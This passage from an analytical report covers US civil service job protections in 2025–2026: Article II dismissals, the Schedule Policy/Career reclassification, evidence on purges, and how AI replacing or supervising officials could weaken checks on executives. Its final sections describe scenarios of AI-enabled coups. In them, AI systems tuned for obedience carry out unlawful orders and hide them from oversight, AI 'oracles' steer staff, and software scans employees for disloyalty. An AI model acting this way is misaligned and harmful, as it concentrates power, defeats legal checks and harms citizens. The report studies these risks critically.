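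Other passages support a narrower reading. The majority relied on Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, for the rule that Congress cannot limit removals, but it inserted the words "of principal officers" into its quotation from him. Story thought Congress could regulate the removal of inferior officers. The Court adopted the same view in *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, and *Slaughter* did not overrule that decision.

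Baker and colleagues argue that the president doesn't need to be able to dismiss inferior officers at will, because he can dismiss the principal officers above them, who can override their decisions. If courts accept this argument, the president keeps control of lawful policy, but an official can still make a superior take open responsibility for a doubtful order. An administration might reply that it can't override thousands of decisions one at a time, and that superiors can't override a decision if officials hide the relevant information from them.

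### The rulings since Slaughter

In July 2026, Judge Nachmanoff issued the first ruling on job protection for career staff after *Slaughter*. The case concerned Comans, who had managed about 450 employees and a budget of around $45 billion. The government had publicly accused her and three colleagues over payments to house migrants in New York hotels, but her dismissal letter cited only Article II. Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* was still good law and that Comans's job protection did not stop the president from doing his constitutional duty. He also doubted that she was an officer. Baker and colleagues think she probably was, because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. If the Supreme Court overruled *Perkins*, two officials of the same rank could have different protection because regulations gave only one of them this kind of authority.

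In *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia entered judgment for Comans on three counts and for the government on four.

Comey's case tested the theory on a prosecutor, whose work is much closer to the core of executive power. The government also relied on a statute that makes prosecutors "subject to removal by the Attorney General". On 26 October 2026 Furman ruled that the attorney general has this power but must follow civil service law on the grounds and procedure for removal. He rejected the constitutional argument as contrary to nearly two centuries of precedent, and said a lower court could not discard that precedent even if recent decisions pointed the other way.

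| Dismissed official | Date of dismissal | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Comans, FEMA | February 2025 | Won on three of seven counts, July 2026 |
| Maurene Comey, prosecutor | July 2025 | Won on her central claims, October 2026 |
| Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, immigration judges | February 2025 | Lost before the MSPB; hearing before a full appeals court due on 10 December 2026 |

Maurene Comey's First Amendment claim was still undecided in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026), from The Dispute Index, a small site that tracks disputes.

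The immigration judges' case could affect far more people. The Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals from the MSPB, agreed in June to hear the case as a full court instead of as the usual three-judge panel. The question, as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog (2026), is whether the civil service law's protections for federal workers conflict with the president's power of removal. In *Quick Take* (2026), Ricketts, who writes for a group supporting the two judges, says the judges are sympathetic plaintiffs because the evidence indicates that the department mistook them for probationary employees. She worries that a weaker case from California, *Rogoff v. Trump*, will reach the Supreme Court first.

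On 4 December 2026, Wagner reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that a federal court had let another immigration judge's case go ahead. By then, two district judges had rejected the Article II theory and the Merit Systems Protection Board had accepted much of it. Neither the Federal Circuit nor the Supreme Court had decided whether it applies to career staff.

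These victories compensate officials but don't necessarily restore the check. Furman ruled 15 months after Comey's dismissal. He gave her back pay and treated her as an employee until December 2025, the month he inferred she had accepted another job, but other prosecutors had taken over her work long before the ruling. Taxpayers pay for such awards, so the awards don't deter a leader much. A president who expects to lose in court may still find a dismissal worthwhile if he only needs the person gone for a year.

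### Effects on competence and conduct

Close elections come fairly near to an experiment on purges. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost with towns where it had narrowly won. Towns with a new party in power replaced more staff, including head teachers and teachers. Test scores in the schools those towns controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a median pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Other local schools showed no effect.

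That is a modest loss, and these were routine changes of government in which the newcomers were not necessarily incompetent. A purge could do more damage if it removed the most experienced people, or less if it left most teachers and clerks alone.

*Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used Brazilian employment records and found that winning parties favoured their own supporters for public jobs, which led to less competent people being hired.

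Historical evidence from the United States is mixed on how much performance improves when civil servants are protected from patronage. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu 2024) found that post offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive after the Pendleton Act covered them. The gains were largest in election years, when patronage would otherwise have caused the most turnover. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez 2024) found that the same act reduced turnover in customs offices and brought in people with better professional backgrounds, but did not make revenue collection more cost-effective.

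In *How Patronage Delivers* (2024), Guillermo Toral argues from Brazilian local government that politicians can monitor their own appointees more easily than other staff and trust them more, which can improve services. But the same monitoring and trust would make it easier for a politician to get an unlawful order carried out. A purge might therefore leave schools and post offices working well while removing the check on the leader.

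Oliveros and Schuster (2018), in *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior*, ran a conjoint experiment in which officials in the Dominican Republic judged hypothetical colleagues. The officials expected colleagues recruited by examination to be less corrupt and to do less political work for parties. They expected job stability to reduce only the political work. The experiment didn't measure actual conduct, but if the officials are right, a purge that removes job security would lead more officials to campaign for the government, and one that also replaced examinations with loyalty tests would increase corruption.

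### Why purges are incomplete

A leader rarely has enough loyal and qualified people to replace everyone he distrusts. Replacing 1 percent of the US government's two million civilian employees would take 20,000 people, five times the number of political appointees. The shortage is worst in specialised work, at least until software can do it. For example, the lawyer Trump chose to charge James Comey had no experience as a prosecutor.

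Mistakes can cancel part of what a purge gains, as in the earlier example of ten loyalists. If the 150 loyalists in the invented ministry always obey but get their part of the work wrong one time in ten, the order's chance of success falls from 82 to 70 percent, which is lower than before the leader hired them. He could leave the posts empty, but then the remaining staff would have to do more work, including all the lawful work that voters expect.

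Turkey's education ministry had to replace tens of thousands of teachers. From 2016 it hired new ones on contracts after an oral interview, which critics said let it select for political loyalty. An interview is a weak test of loyalty because a candidate who needs a job can easily give the expected answers. Officials who survive a purge by pretending to agree are also unreliable, since they may obey for years and then stop as soon as the leader looks likely to lose.

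New staff also have interests of their own. Before 2013 Erdoğan's government had relied on Gülen's followers in the police and the courts against a shared enemy, the secular establishment. These followers helped to imprison hundreds of military officers and other opponents in trials that later collapsed. In December 2013 police and prosecutors whom the government regarded as Gülenists opened a corruption investigation into ministers' families and associates. The government removed thousands of police officers, and after 2016 it purged the movement from the rest of the state. Other religious and nationalist groups reportedly gained many of the vacant posts, so Erdoğan still depended on officials whose first loyalty might lie elsewhere.

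Dismissed officials can also sue or criticize the government, which they could not risk while employed. A prosecutor who fears for her job may say nothing about an improper instruction, but once the government has dismissed her, it has much less to threaten her with. Comey sued, and Candela writes publicly about the department that dismissed her. Turkey reduced this risk by imprisoning many of those it dismissed and cancelling their passports. A government that still faces independent courts and newspapers can't silence former officials so easily.

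## Reclassifying career jobs: from Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

The Trump administration has to defend its Article II dismissals one person at a time. Reclassification avoids this by moving a job into a legal category without protection, so the administration can dismiss whoever holds it without giving a reason or facing an appeal. It also affects officials nobody plans to dismiss, because they know how easy dismissal has become.

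### The orders and rules, 2020 to 2026

Most US civil servants work in the competitive service. Jobs that agencies fill in other ways belong to the excepted service, which is divided into lettered schedules. Schedule C, for example, covers political appointees in confidential or policy jobs.

On 21 October 2020, thirteen days before the presidential election, Trump signed Executive Order 13957, which created Schedule F, a category for career jobs that influence policy and whose holders could be fired at will. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, drew up a list of jobs to move, but few other agencies submitted one. Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before the government had moved anyone. The National Treasury Employees Union, which had sued within days of the order, then dropped its case, so no court ruled on the plan.

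Another president could have reissued the Schedule F order on his first day. In April 2024 Biden's Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tried to make that harder with a formal rule, which an agency can normally repeal only after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. The rule defined policy-making jobs as political appointments, set procedures for moving career jobs, and let employees moved against their will appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

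Trump reissued the order on 20 January 2025 as Executive Order 14171, with amendments and a new name, Schedule Policy/Career. The order also purported to nullify the parts of the 2024 rule that obstructed it, but OPM still went through the formal repeal process. OPM's final rule, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), reports about 40,500 comments, of which, by OPM's count, 94 percent opposed the change and 5 percent supported it. These figures are a poor measure of public opinion because organised campaigns can produce them. The new rule took effect on 9 March 2026, almost 14 months after the inauguration, so the 2024 rule probably delayed the change for staff by about a year.

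The 2026 rule left it to the president to move jobs into Schedule Policy/Career, rather than moving any itself. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary but does not count the president as an agency. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed a further order, number 14410, with a 229-page appendix listing the jobs he was moving. Agencies had seven days to notify the people in those jobs.

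### How one phrase removes the protections

Reclassification depends on a phrase in the civil service statutes for jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Chapter 75 of the personnel code, which governs dismissal for misconduct and other causes, does not cover excepted-service jobs once the president or OPM has determined that they have this character. Section 2302, which bans reprisals against whistleblowers and employees who refuse unlawful orders, does not cover jobs that the government has excepted because of this character. Chapter 43, on poor performance, has no such exclusion but lets OPM add one by regulation, which OPM did in 2026.

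A president can therefore remove most of an official's protection by making a finding about the job. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the June order, makes that finding in one sentence for every job in the appendix. In the next sentence, it finds the change "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration", which is the test for taking jobs out of the competitive service.

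| | Tenured career official | Official in Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for misconduct | Written notice, reasons and a chance to reply | No required procedure |
| Dismissal for poor performance | Notice and usually a chance to improve | No required procedure |
| Appeal | Merit Systems Protection Board | None |
| Complaint about a reprisal | Office of Special Counsel | The employing agency |
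| Hiring | On merit | On merit |
| Layoffs | Standard procedures | Standard procedures |

Officials cannot appeal the reclassification, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Some may also lose their union. Federal law excludes employees who formulate or influence agency policy from bargaining units, and agencies must ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority to decide whether the reclassified jobs belong in them. Brazilian officials were more willing to resist openly when a professional association supported them, so losing a union could make American officials less willing to refuse orders.

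The June order directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for "outstanding work" by Schedule Policy/Career employees. It also denies severance pay to those whose dismissal notice cites poor performance or misconduct. Since these employees cannot appeal to the board, the agency's own description of the dismissal can decide whether it owes severance.

### When the agency investigates itself

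On paper, reclassified officials keep their protection against reprisals. In the memo *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, OPM director Kupor (2026) tells agencies to adopt policies against all the practices that section 2302 bans, including punishing an employee for refusing to break the law.

A tenured official who believes a dismissal was illegal can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which is outside the agency and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to suspend the dismissal while it investigates. Defense One's *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) reports that complaints from Schedule Policy/Career employees go to their own agency's general counsel. A general counsel is usually an appointee whose job is to advise the agency's leaders. If the employee was dismissed for refusing an order, the same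 office may already have approved that order as lawful.

An honest general counsel could still advise the agency to reverse the dismissal, but the agency's head could ignore the advice, and the dismissed official could not take the case to the board. The June order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

Officials at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told Federal News Network that employees can still sue in federal district court over discrimination or retaliation. That may be true of claims under a separate law, such as one against racial discrimination. But for ordinary dismissals, OPM itself cites *United States v. Fausto* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that employees outside chapter 75 could not challenge their removal in district court.

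Officials lose less protection through reclassification than they would have a few years ago, because Trump has already removed the special counsel and a member of the appeal board. A tenured official who complains today may find that neither the special counsel's office nor the board is very independent. A later president or Congress could restore their independence, but reclassified officials would still have no access to them.

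### One official, before and after

In an invented example, a career official at GS-15, the highest grade on the General Schedule pay scale, runs an office that pays transport grants to cities under a formula set by Congress. A political appointee tells her to withhold one city's payment because its mayor has sued the administration. She replies in writing that this would break the law and that she will not sign.

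If she has tenure, the appointee can still give the file to someone else or put her on leave, as the administration did with David Lebryk at the Treasury. Dismissing her is harder. The agency normally has to give her 30 days' written notice with specific reasons, let her see and answer its evidence, and issue a written decision. She can appeal to the board, where the agency must prove its charges and she can argue that it dismissed her for refusing an unlawful order. Her written refusal would be awkward evidence for the agency, and its lawyers would probably warn the appointee about it.

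An agency can dismiss an employee in Schedule Policy/Career the same day. It does not have to show her evidence or wait for a reply. She can complain to the general counsel, and can try to sue if she finds a legal claim that a court will hear.

The city may lose its money in both versions, because another official can sign. When an order needs only one signature, reclassification mainly affects whether an official refuses, and hardly helps the leader get the order carried out after a refusal.

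In the earlier model, an official who expected obeying to cost her $20,000 and who would lose $100,000 if dismissed refused as long as the risk of dismissal was below 20 percent. Suppose she believes the risk is 10 percent with tenure and 40 percent without it. Losing tenure raises her expected cost of refusing from $10,000 to $40,000, so she obeys. A colleague who would pay $50,000 to avoid breaking the law refuses under both systems, and one who would pay only $5,000 obeys under both. Reclassification changes the behaviour of an unknown number of officials in between.

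### Which jobs moved

OPM first estimated that about 50,000 employees, or around 2.5 percent of the civilian workforce, would lose their protection. The June order moved about 8,000 employees, or 0.4 percent, in more than 4,800 positions (several people can hold the same position). According to the administration, 97 percent of the positions are at GS-15 or above. Most of the exceptions, at GS-13 and GS-14, are in OMB.

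Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, built a dataset from the job titles in the appendix. Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce had the most positions, in that order, roughly in line with their size. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* puts the Defense Department's share at more than 1,600. Other agencies differed far more than their size would suggest:

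| Agency | Positions moved | Employees | Positions per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | 137 | 518 | 26 |
| Department of Agriculture | 81 | More than 74,000 | About 0.1 |

OMB is small, but most federal spending passes through it. The 2019 freeze on military aid to Ukraine depended on documents its staff prepared, and the career official who questioned the freeze worked there.

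Bednar found that the most common words in the job titles were managerial, such as "supervisory" and "director". The appendix also includes many lawyers and human resources staff, as well as budget and procurement staff. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it includes epidemiologists and physicians. Bednar concludes that the list has more to do with running agencies internally than with policy, although he warns that one cannot tell what a person does from a title alone.

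The list matters more for unlawful orders than its length suggests, because lawyers, budget staff and procurement officers often handle an order before it reaches the people who carry it out. A tenured analyst may also find less support for an objection once her supervisor is easy to dismiss. In 2016, Poland's government likewise focused on a small number of directors and their deputies.

Outsiders cannot easily check the administration's figures because the appendix identifies jobs by internal codes. More than 50 Democratic lawmakers asked for details in July (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). A Defense Department employee told the news site Government Executive that all of their supervisors were on the list and that none had any authority over policy, according to a report in Defense One.

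### After the June order

Bednar wrote that immediate, unexplained dismissals would confirm critics' worst fears. Nobody appears to have publicly reported a dismissal under the schedule since then, though agencies do not have to announce one. A memo sent to agencies five days after the order, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026), lists a sample termination notice among its templates.

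The category has begun to grow. In June an official said there were no plans to add more job titles for the moment. By August the State Department, which had moved 100 positions in the first round, was reviewing jobs at GS-13 and GS-14, according to Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*. The department's questionnaire asked whether an employee drafts documents with policy recommendations, reviews unpublished policy memos or represents the department before other organisations. Much of a foreign ministry's ordinary work fits one of those descriptions. Staff did not know how many "yes" answers it would take for them to lose their protection.

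Agencies are also advertising new jobs as at-will. *Undermining independence and eroding transparency*, an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that campaigns for a merit-based civil service, found 137 such postings on the government's jobs site as of 12 August. They included entry-level posts, airport security officers and a rehabilitation counsellor for veterans. Others involved audits, public records requests or support for administrative law judges, who decide disputes between agencies and the public. Some were listed only as jobs that "may" be in the schedule, and agencies could have pasted in OPM's recommended wording without much thought, but a rehabilitation counsellor has no obvious role in making policy.

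Bednar suspects that the administration kept the first list short so that it could later add jobs that fit the statute less well if a court approved the schedule for senior managers. The administration says the president wanted to concentrate on the most senior policy officials. The State Department's review makes Bednar's account more plausible but does not establish what the administration intended in June.

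In 2025 Trump issued an executive order creating Schedule G, a separate category of political appointees. It is for noncareer staff who make or advocate policy, a group that Schedule C did not clearly cover. In October 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse 2026) reported that the administration was already using Schedule G, although no regulation had formally established it. OPM replied that the executive order and its own guidance were enough. With both schedules, a president can dismiss career officials more easily and appoint more people of his own choosing, though he cannot lawfully use a Schedule G appointment to fill a career post.

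### The lawsuits

Three main lawsuits challenge the schedule. The National Treasury Employees Union filed one on inauguration day in 2025. Protect Democracy's *Defending civil servants and their ability to work for the American people* (2025) describes another, filed on behalf of a whistleblower organisation and an association of current and retired federal employees. The third, before a court in Maryland, combines earlier cases by several unions and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility.

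All three lawsuits spent long periods waiting for the government to act. In 2025 the government argued that it might never apply the policy to the people suing, which made one of the union cases too speculative (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*). The June order weakened that argument, and the groups updated their complaints. On 7 October the government asked the judge in the Treasury employees' case to dismiss it, and by 18 October she had not ruled (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*). At the end of October, Justice Connection was still urging the court in the whistleblower case to rule promptly (*OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights*, 2026).

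Individual officials may struggle to time a lawsuit. An employment lawyer quoted by Defense One said that officials suffer no legal harm until their agency acts against them, since some will keep their jobs until they retire. Once an agency dismisses them, the government can cite *Fausto* to argue that no court may hear the case. The unions and associations are trying to avoid this problem by challenging the whole schedule.

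The October ruling for Maurene Comey does not help reclassified officials much. She won because civil service law still covered her job, and reclassification takes a job outside most of that law. An administration that loses its Article II argument could still make some of the same people easier to fire by reclassifying them, including at the Justice Department, where the June order covered more than 100 job descriptions.

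### What the statute allows

The central legal question is whether a career job can have a policy-making character. The plaintiffs argue that Congress meant the phrase to cover only political appointees, as the 2024 rule had said. The government replies that the statute describes the character of a position and lets the president determine it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has recognised the exception for senior or policy-making positions but has never defined its terms.

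The text of section 7511 gives the government's reading some support, because the words that create the exclusion do not mention political appointment. But the administration reads the phrase very broadly. Its guidance covers work that involves "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals, so an assistant who emails a draft regulation to colleagues might qualify. A judge could accept that some senior career officials make policy and still reject many of the jobs agencies have put in the category.

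Supporters and opponents of the reclassification can both cite history. In its final rule, the Office of Personnel Management points out that the Pendleton Act of 1883 left most dismissals to managers, and that non-veteran employees generally could not appeal to an outside body until the 1970s. It also cites a 1963 decision that let an agency remove a policy official whom his superiors did not trust to advance their policies.

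Opponents can point to *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), in which an appeals court held that an agency had to follow dismissal procedures before taking an employee out of the competitive service by reclassifying the job. OPM answers that in 1978 Congress repealed the wording on which *Roth* was based. The same court later struck down a reclassification in *NTEU v. Horner* because OPM had not justified it, and held that judges must seriously review whether such exceptions are necessary. OPM says it has now explained its reasons at length. The administration also hopes to avoid that kind of review by having the president move the jobs.

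The constitutional objection is that tenured officials have a property interest in their jobs and that the government has taken it without notice or a hearing. Bednar considers this claim plausible, but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to it than the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service thinks the property interest is less clear if the orders are lawful, since the statute that created the protection also allowed the president to make exceptions.

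### The government's case

The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program and cannot hold anyone responsible if permanent officials obstruct it. Officials who draft regulations or choose who receives grants exercise power on the president's behalf, so he should be able to remove them if they use it badly. This argument is stronger for policy officials than for most civil servants, and it does not depend on whether the president's policies are wise.

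The government also says ordinary dismissal is too slow. The June order reports that barely two fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. Two thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never dismiss or reassign underperforming managers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, removals and appeals often take a year or more.

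The fact sheet cites, as evidence of resistance by officials, a poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they considered it bad policy. It also says career staff in his first term refused to work on racial discrimination cases in higher education and on rules about sex discrimination in schools. Former appointees had described similar episodes to the America First Policy Institute.

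The administration denies that it is reviving patronage and promises in the fact sheet that political affiliation will play no part in dismissals. Agencies must still hire for these jobs on merit and may not require pledges of loyalty to the president. A senior official told reporters that employees who do their jobs competently "have nothing to be afraid of".

The surveys are reasonable evidence that supervisors find it difficult to dismiss employees, and even many critics accept that it can be. But the surveys measure what supervisors believe, and supervisors who expect to fail may never try to dismiss anyone. The surveys also aren't evidence that at-will employment is the right remedy. The administration has separately proposed faster removal for serious misconduct across the workforce, which would address part of the problem and could leave appeals in place.

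The poll is more worrying for anyone who thinks officials should carry out lawful policy, because respondents were asked about exactly that. But their answers were hypothetical, like those in the surveys of Brazilian officials, and the fact sheet omits the number of respondents. Officials interviewed during Trump's first term mostly disliked his policies but carried them out anyway.

### The critics' case

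Critics say the schedule can change how officials behave even if no one is dismissed. A State Department employee told Government Executive that if the department made their job at-will, "I'm going to more carefully tailor what I'm saying." The employee also expected colleagues to become less willing to give advice that went against the administration's direction. The president of the American Federation of Government Employees similarly predicted that employees would be less willing to report waste and fraud.

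If they are right, internal warnings, which come before any refusal, would disappear first. A leader may then give an unlawful order without knowing it is unlawful, because nobody wanted to say so. Presidents with lawful plans would also lose useful criticism. Appointees at the Labor Department in Trump's first term thought that attacks by hostile lawyers had improved the final rules.

The promise not to dismiss officials for political reasons is also hard to check. The executive order requires officials to "faithfully implement administration policies" and makes failure to do so a ground for removal. An agency could treat a written legal objection as such a failure. If the agency gives no reason for the dismissal, the official has little evidence to show that it was political. The ban on political dismissals would restrain an administration that wanted to obey it, but a dismissed official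 has no independent body to appeal to.

The evidence for these warnings is thin so far, consisting mainly of a few anonymous interviews and the expectations of unions, which have an interest in job protection. The Partnership for Public Service adds that many state personnel managers think at-will employment makes government jobs less attractive, but this bears more on recruitment than on whether officials refuse orders. Several American states have employed many of their officials at will for decades, and their governments still function, but they have seldom faced the kind of presidential orders at issue here.

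### What nobody has measured

No study has compared how often officials refuse unlawful orders before and after reclassification. The closest research is the 2017 Brazilian survey and the American experiment on retaliation. Their results conflict, and neither study followed people who had lost their protection.

The June order makes a better comparison possible. Within a single department, some GS-15 officials lost their protection in June and others kept it. Researchers could survey both groups and ask how often they had put a legal objection in writing in the past six months. The groups would not match perfectly, because agencies chose to reclassify the jobs they considered more influential. Officials who fear dismissal might also refuse to answer, as most of the federal employees approached in earlier studies did.

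Official complaint figures will become less useful for this purpose. The Office of Special Counsel reports each year on complaints from across the government, but complaints from reclassified officials will now go to dozens of separate legal offices, which the June order does not require to publish a count. A fall in the special counsel's figures could mean that officials have stopped reporting reprisals, or only that they now report them to someone else.

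## What happens to the check when AI does officials' work

Even an official who can be fired at will can refuse an order, and a leader who fires her has to find someone else to carry it out. Giving officials' tasks to AI systems could remove that need. For this reason, several researchers argue that it would weaken the check on executives more thoroughly than a purge.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that power is spread through society because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about coups, but it also covers democratic backsliding. A head of state could replace government employees, who may refuse an order or report it, with AI systems that are loyal to him. This worries the three most in institutions that exist to restrain the executive,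 such as electoral commissions. They don't expect AI systems to be unconditionally loyal by default, because they expect pressure for systems that follow the law. In one of their scenarios, however, a popular president insists on systems that put his directives first and check legality only minimally. Officials resign in protest, but the judiciary lets him go ahead.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that practical limits have restrained presidents more than constitutional ones. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) describe specific protections that could disappear once AI carries out the orders. The Forethought paper assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts,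 whereas Rozenshtein thinks the tools of 2025, or of the few years after it, would be enough.

### What a purge leaves in place

After a purge, a leader still relies on people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In the invented ministry of 1,000, after the leader had dismissed his suspects and hired loyalists, 20 officials remained who would refuse an unlawful order. Even the loyalists might refuse an order that was bad enough. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to think that AI systems would by default share the motives that make people refuse, and they expect developers to optimise the systems for obedience unless the law requires something else. When AI does officials' work, the check therefore depends largely on whether the models refuse some unlawful instructions.

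If one model does the work of all ten offices in the earlier example, it gives no more protection than a single office. A leader can also test orders on a model beforehand and have engineers adjust it until it complies, which he can't do with an official who is only pretending to be loyal.

Replacing only some of the officials with AI would already help the leader. Suppose an AI system that always complies takes over seven of the ten offices, and the three remaining officials each comply 90 percent of the time. The order now gets through 73 percent of the time, up from 35 percent, and the leader has only three people to watch. If he can replace each refuser once, the order gets through 97 percent of the time.

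*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on research by Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Widespread AI could reduce this variety and make a bureaucracy less able to resist extreme policies. Schmitz and Bryson reject the picture of AI as a crowd of identical clerks, because no countable number of systems replaces a given number of people. They think the reality is worse, because an agency may also have too few staff left to cope with a crisis or preserve what it has learned.

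Officials can resist by delaying when a superior doesn't know how long a task should take. A purge may lengthen delays, because the loyalists who replace officials don't know the job. Software usually runs at a speed the leader can measure, so an unexplained delay is easier to notice. This would also help governments carry out lawful policies. An AI system would probably have prepared the 2020 school-lunch notice in minutes.

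Officials' limited hours also protect the public, though nobody planned it that way. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that agencies would pursue only serious violations. Unlike a purge of officials, AI would add enforcement capacity, which an executive could use to enforce every rule against everyone or, as the Forethought paper warns, to target political opponents.

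An order is more likely to be disclosed when more people know about it. Suppose 40 people handle an order and each has an independent 3 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 70 percent. If AI reduces the number of people to four, the chance falls to 11 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib as scandals that came to light because an insider spoke up. They expect agencies to build AI systems that keep government secrets, and think officials may give these systems their most controversial work for that reason. A purge, in contrast, creates former officials who can talk and have less to lose.

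Loyalists who carry out an unlawful order also risk prosecution under the next government. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies can control officials through penalties because people value their time, rank and freedom. An AI system has no pension or freedom to lose, so the expected penalty in the earlier model, qK, would fall only on the people who gave the order or set up the system. With fewer people at risk, a leader could promise pardons more credibly, for example to four people instead of four hundred.

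This concentration could also work against him. In a large ministry each official can blame the others, but prosecutors would have little doubt about which of four people to charge. But they would first have to establish that the government was responsible, which could be hard. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an AI system that hacks a rival politician without revealing who is using it.

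Speed matters most for the courts. In the earlier example, a court had a 47 percent chance of stopping an order that took six months to carry out. If AI carries out the order in a day, the chance falls to about one in 300. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people would then have to seek a remedy after the harm, which is harder to obtain against the federal government. Some steps would stay slow, because an agency must normally publish a regulation and wait for public comments even if AI drafts it overnight. The danger is greater for orders with no waiting period, such as a freeze on payments.

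### AI that supervises officials

A leader can also use AI to control the officials he keeps. Rozenshtein describes a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to predict what he would want. Agencies could check every memo and recommendation against its predictions. Rozenshtein estimates that a president has time for 20 or 30 major issues, but the proxy could also predict his position on matters he had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. White House staff would show him a sample of its decisions from time to time and correct it where he disagreed.

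In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation from December 2025, the law professor Jack Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether computers would replace officials or help the president direct them. Rozenshtein said both were possible. He said career staff might have to clear policy decisions with an "oracle" before acting. In routine cases such as asylum applications, a central model could score each file, and the White House could tune the model to approve more or fewer applications.

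An AI oracle that told officials what the president wanted could work without firing anyone, so a court ruling that protected tenure would not stop it. Officials could no longer claim to be unsure of the president's wishes. The oracle's approval might also ease an official's conscience, much as a signed legal opinion does. But people would still do the work, so they could still refuse or leak, and requiring them to clear decisions with the oracle might leave a useful record.

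A government can also use AI to look for disloyalty among its employees. According to Rozenshtein's lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, a model that Meta released for anyone to run, to classify federal employees' replies to its "Fork in the Road" email in early 2025. He told Goldsmith that he knew of this only from public reporting and did not know how far the effort had gone. He expects a government could scan all employees' email and chat messages in the same way, because employees have little legal privacy at work.

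Such monitoring would deter slow-walking more than open refusal, which superiors notice anyway. The official in the earlier model refuses when the risk of dismissal is below 20 percent. Suppose stalling carries a 5 percent risk when a busy appointee supervises her and a 40 percent risk when software compares her work with every colleague's. She will stall in the first case and obey in the second, even though she still has her job and all her legal rights.

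Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes well enough. His example was a second American strike on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith also thought presidents learn from the facts and arguments that agencies bring them, and that a model built to repeat a president's existing views might not supply these. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replied that the model only has to represent the president better than millions of employees do. He expects it to matter most in obscure offices that no appointee has time to supervise.

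DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects information to flow in the opposite direction, with AI agents drawing on departments' data to advise the president in the Oval Office. This would reduce the advantage officials have from knowing more about their work than the president does. If an administrator said a database was too hard to search, the president could ask the model whether that was true. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber.

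The democratic case for a proxy is fairly strong. Goldsmith pointed out that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy, and asked why giving the president better control of it would be dictatorial if the AI still followed the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would. He also suggested that people ask how they would feel if a president from the other party had the same tool.

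### How Robodebt worked

Governments automated decisions about citizens long before they had AI agents, so there is some evidence of what happens when software takes over checks that officials used to make. The best-documented case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2015 to 2019 used an unlawful calculation to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The calculation was simple arithmetic, and the scheme's main purpose was to save money.

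Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt spread these earnings evenly across the fortnights they covered. If the result was higher than the income a person had reported, the system could treat the difference as undeclared earnings.

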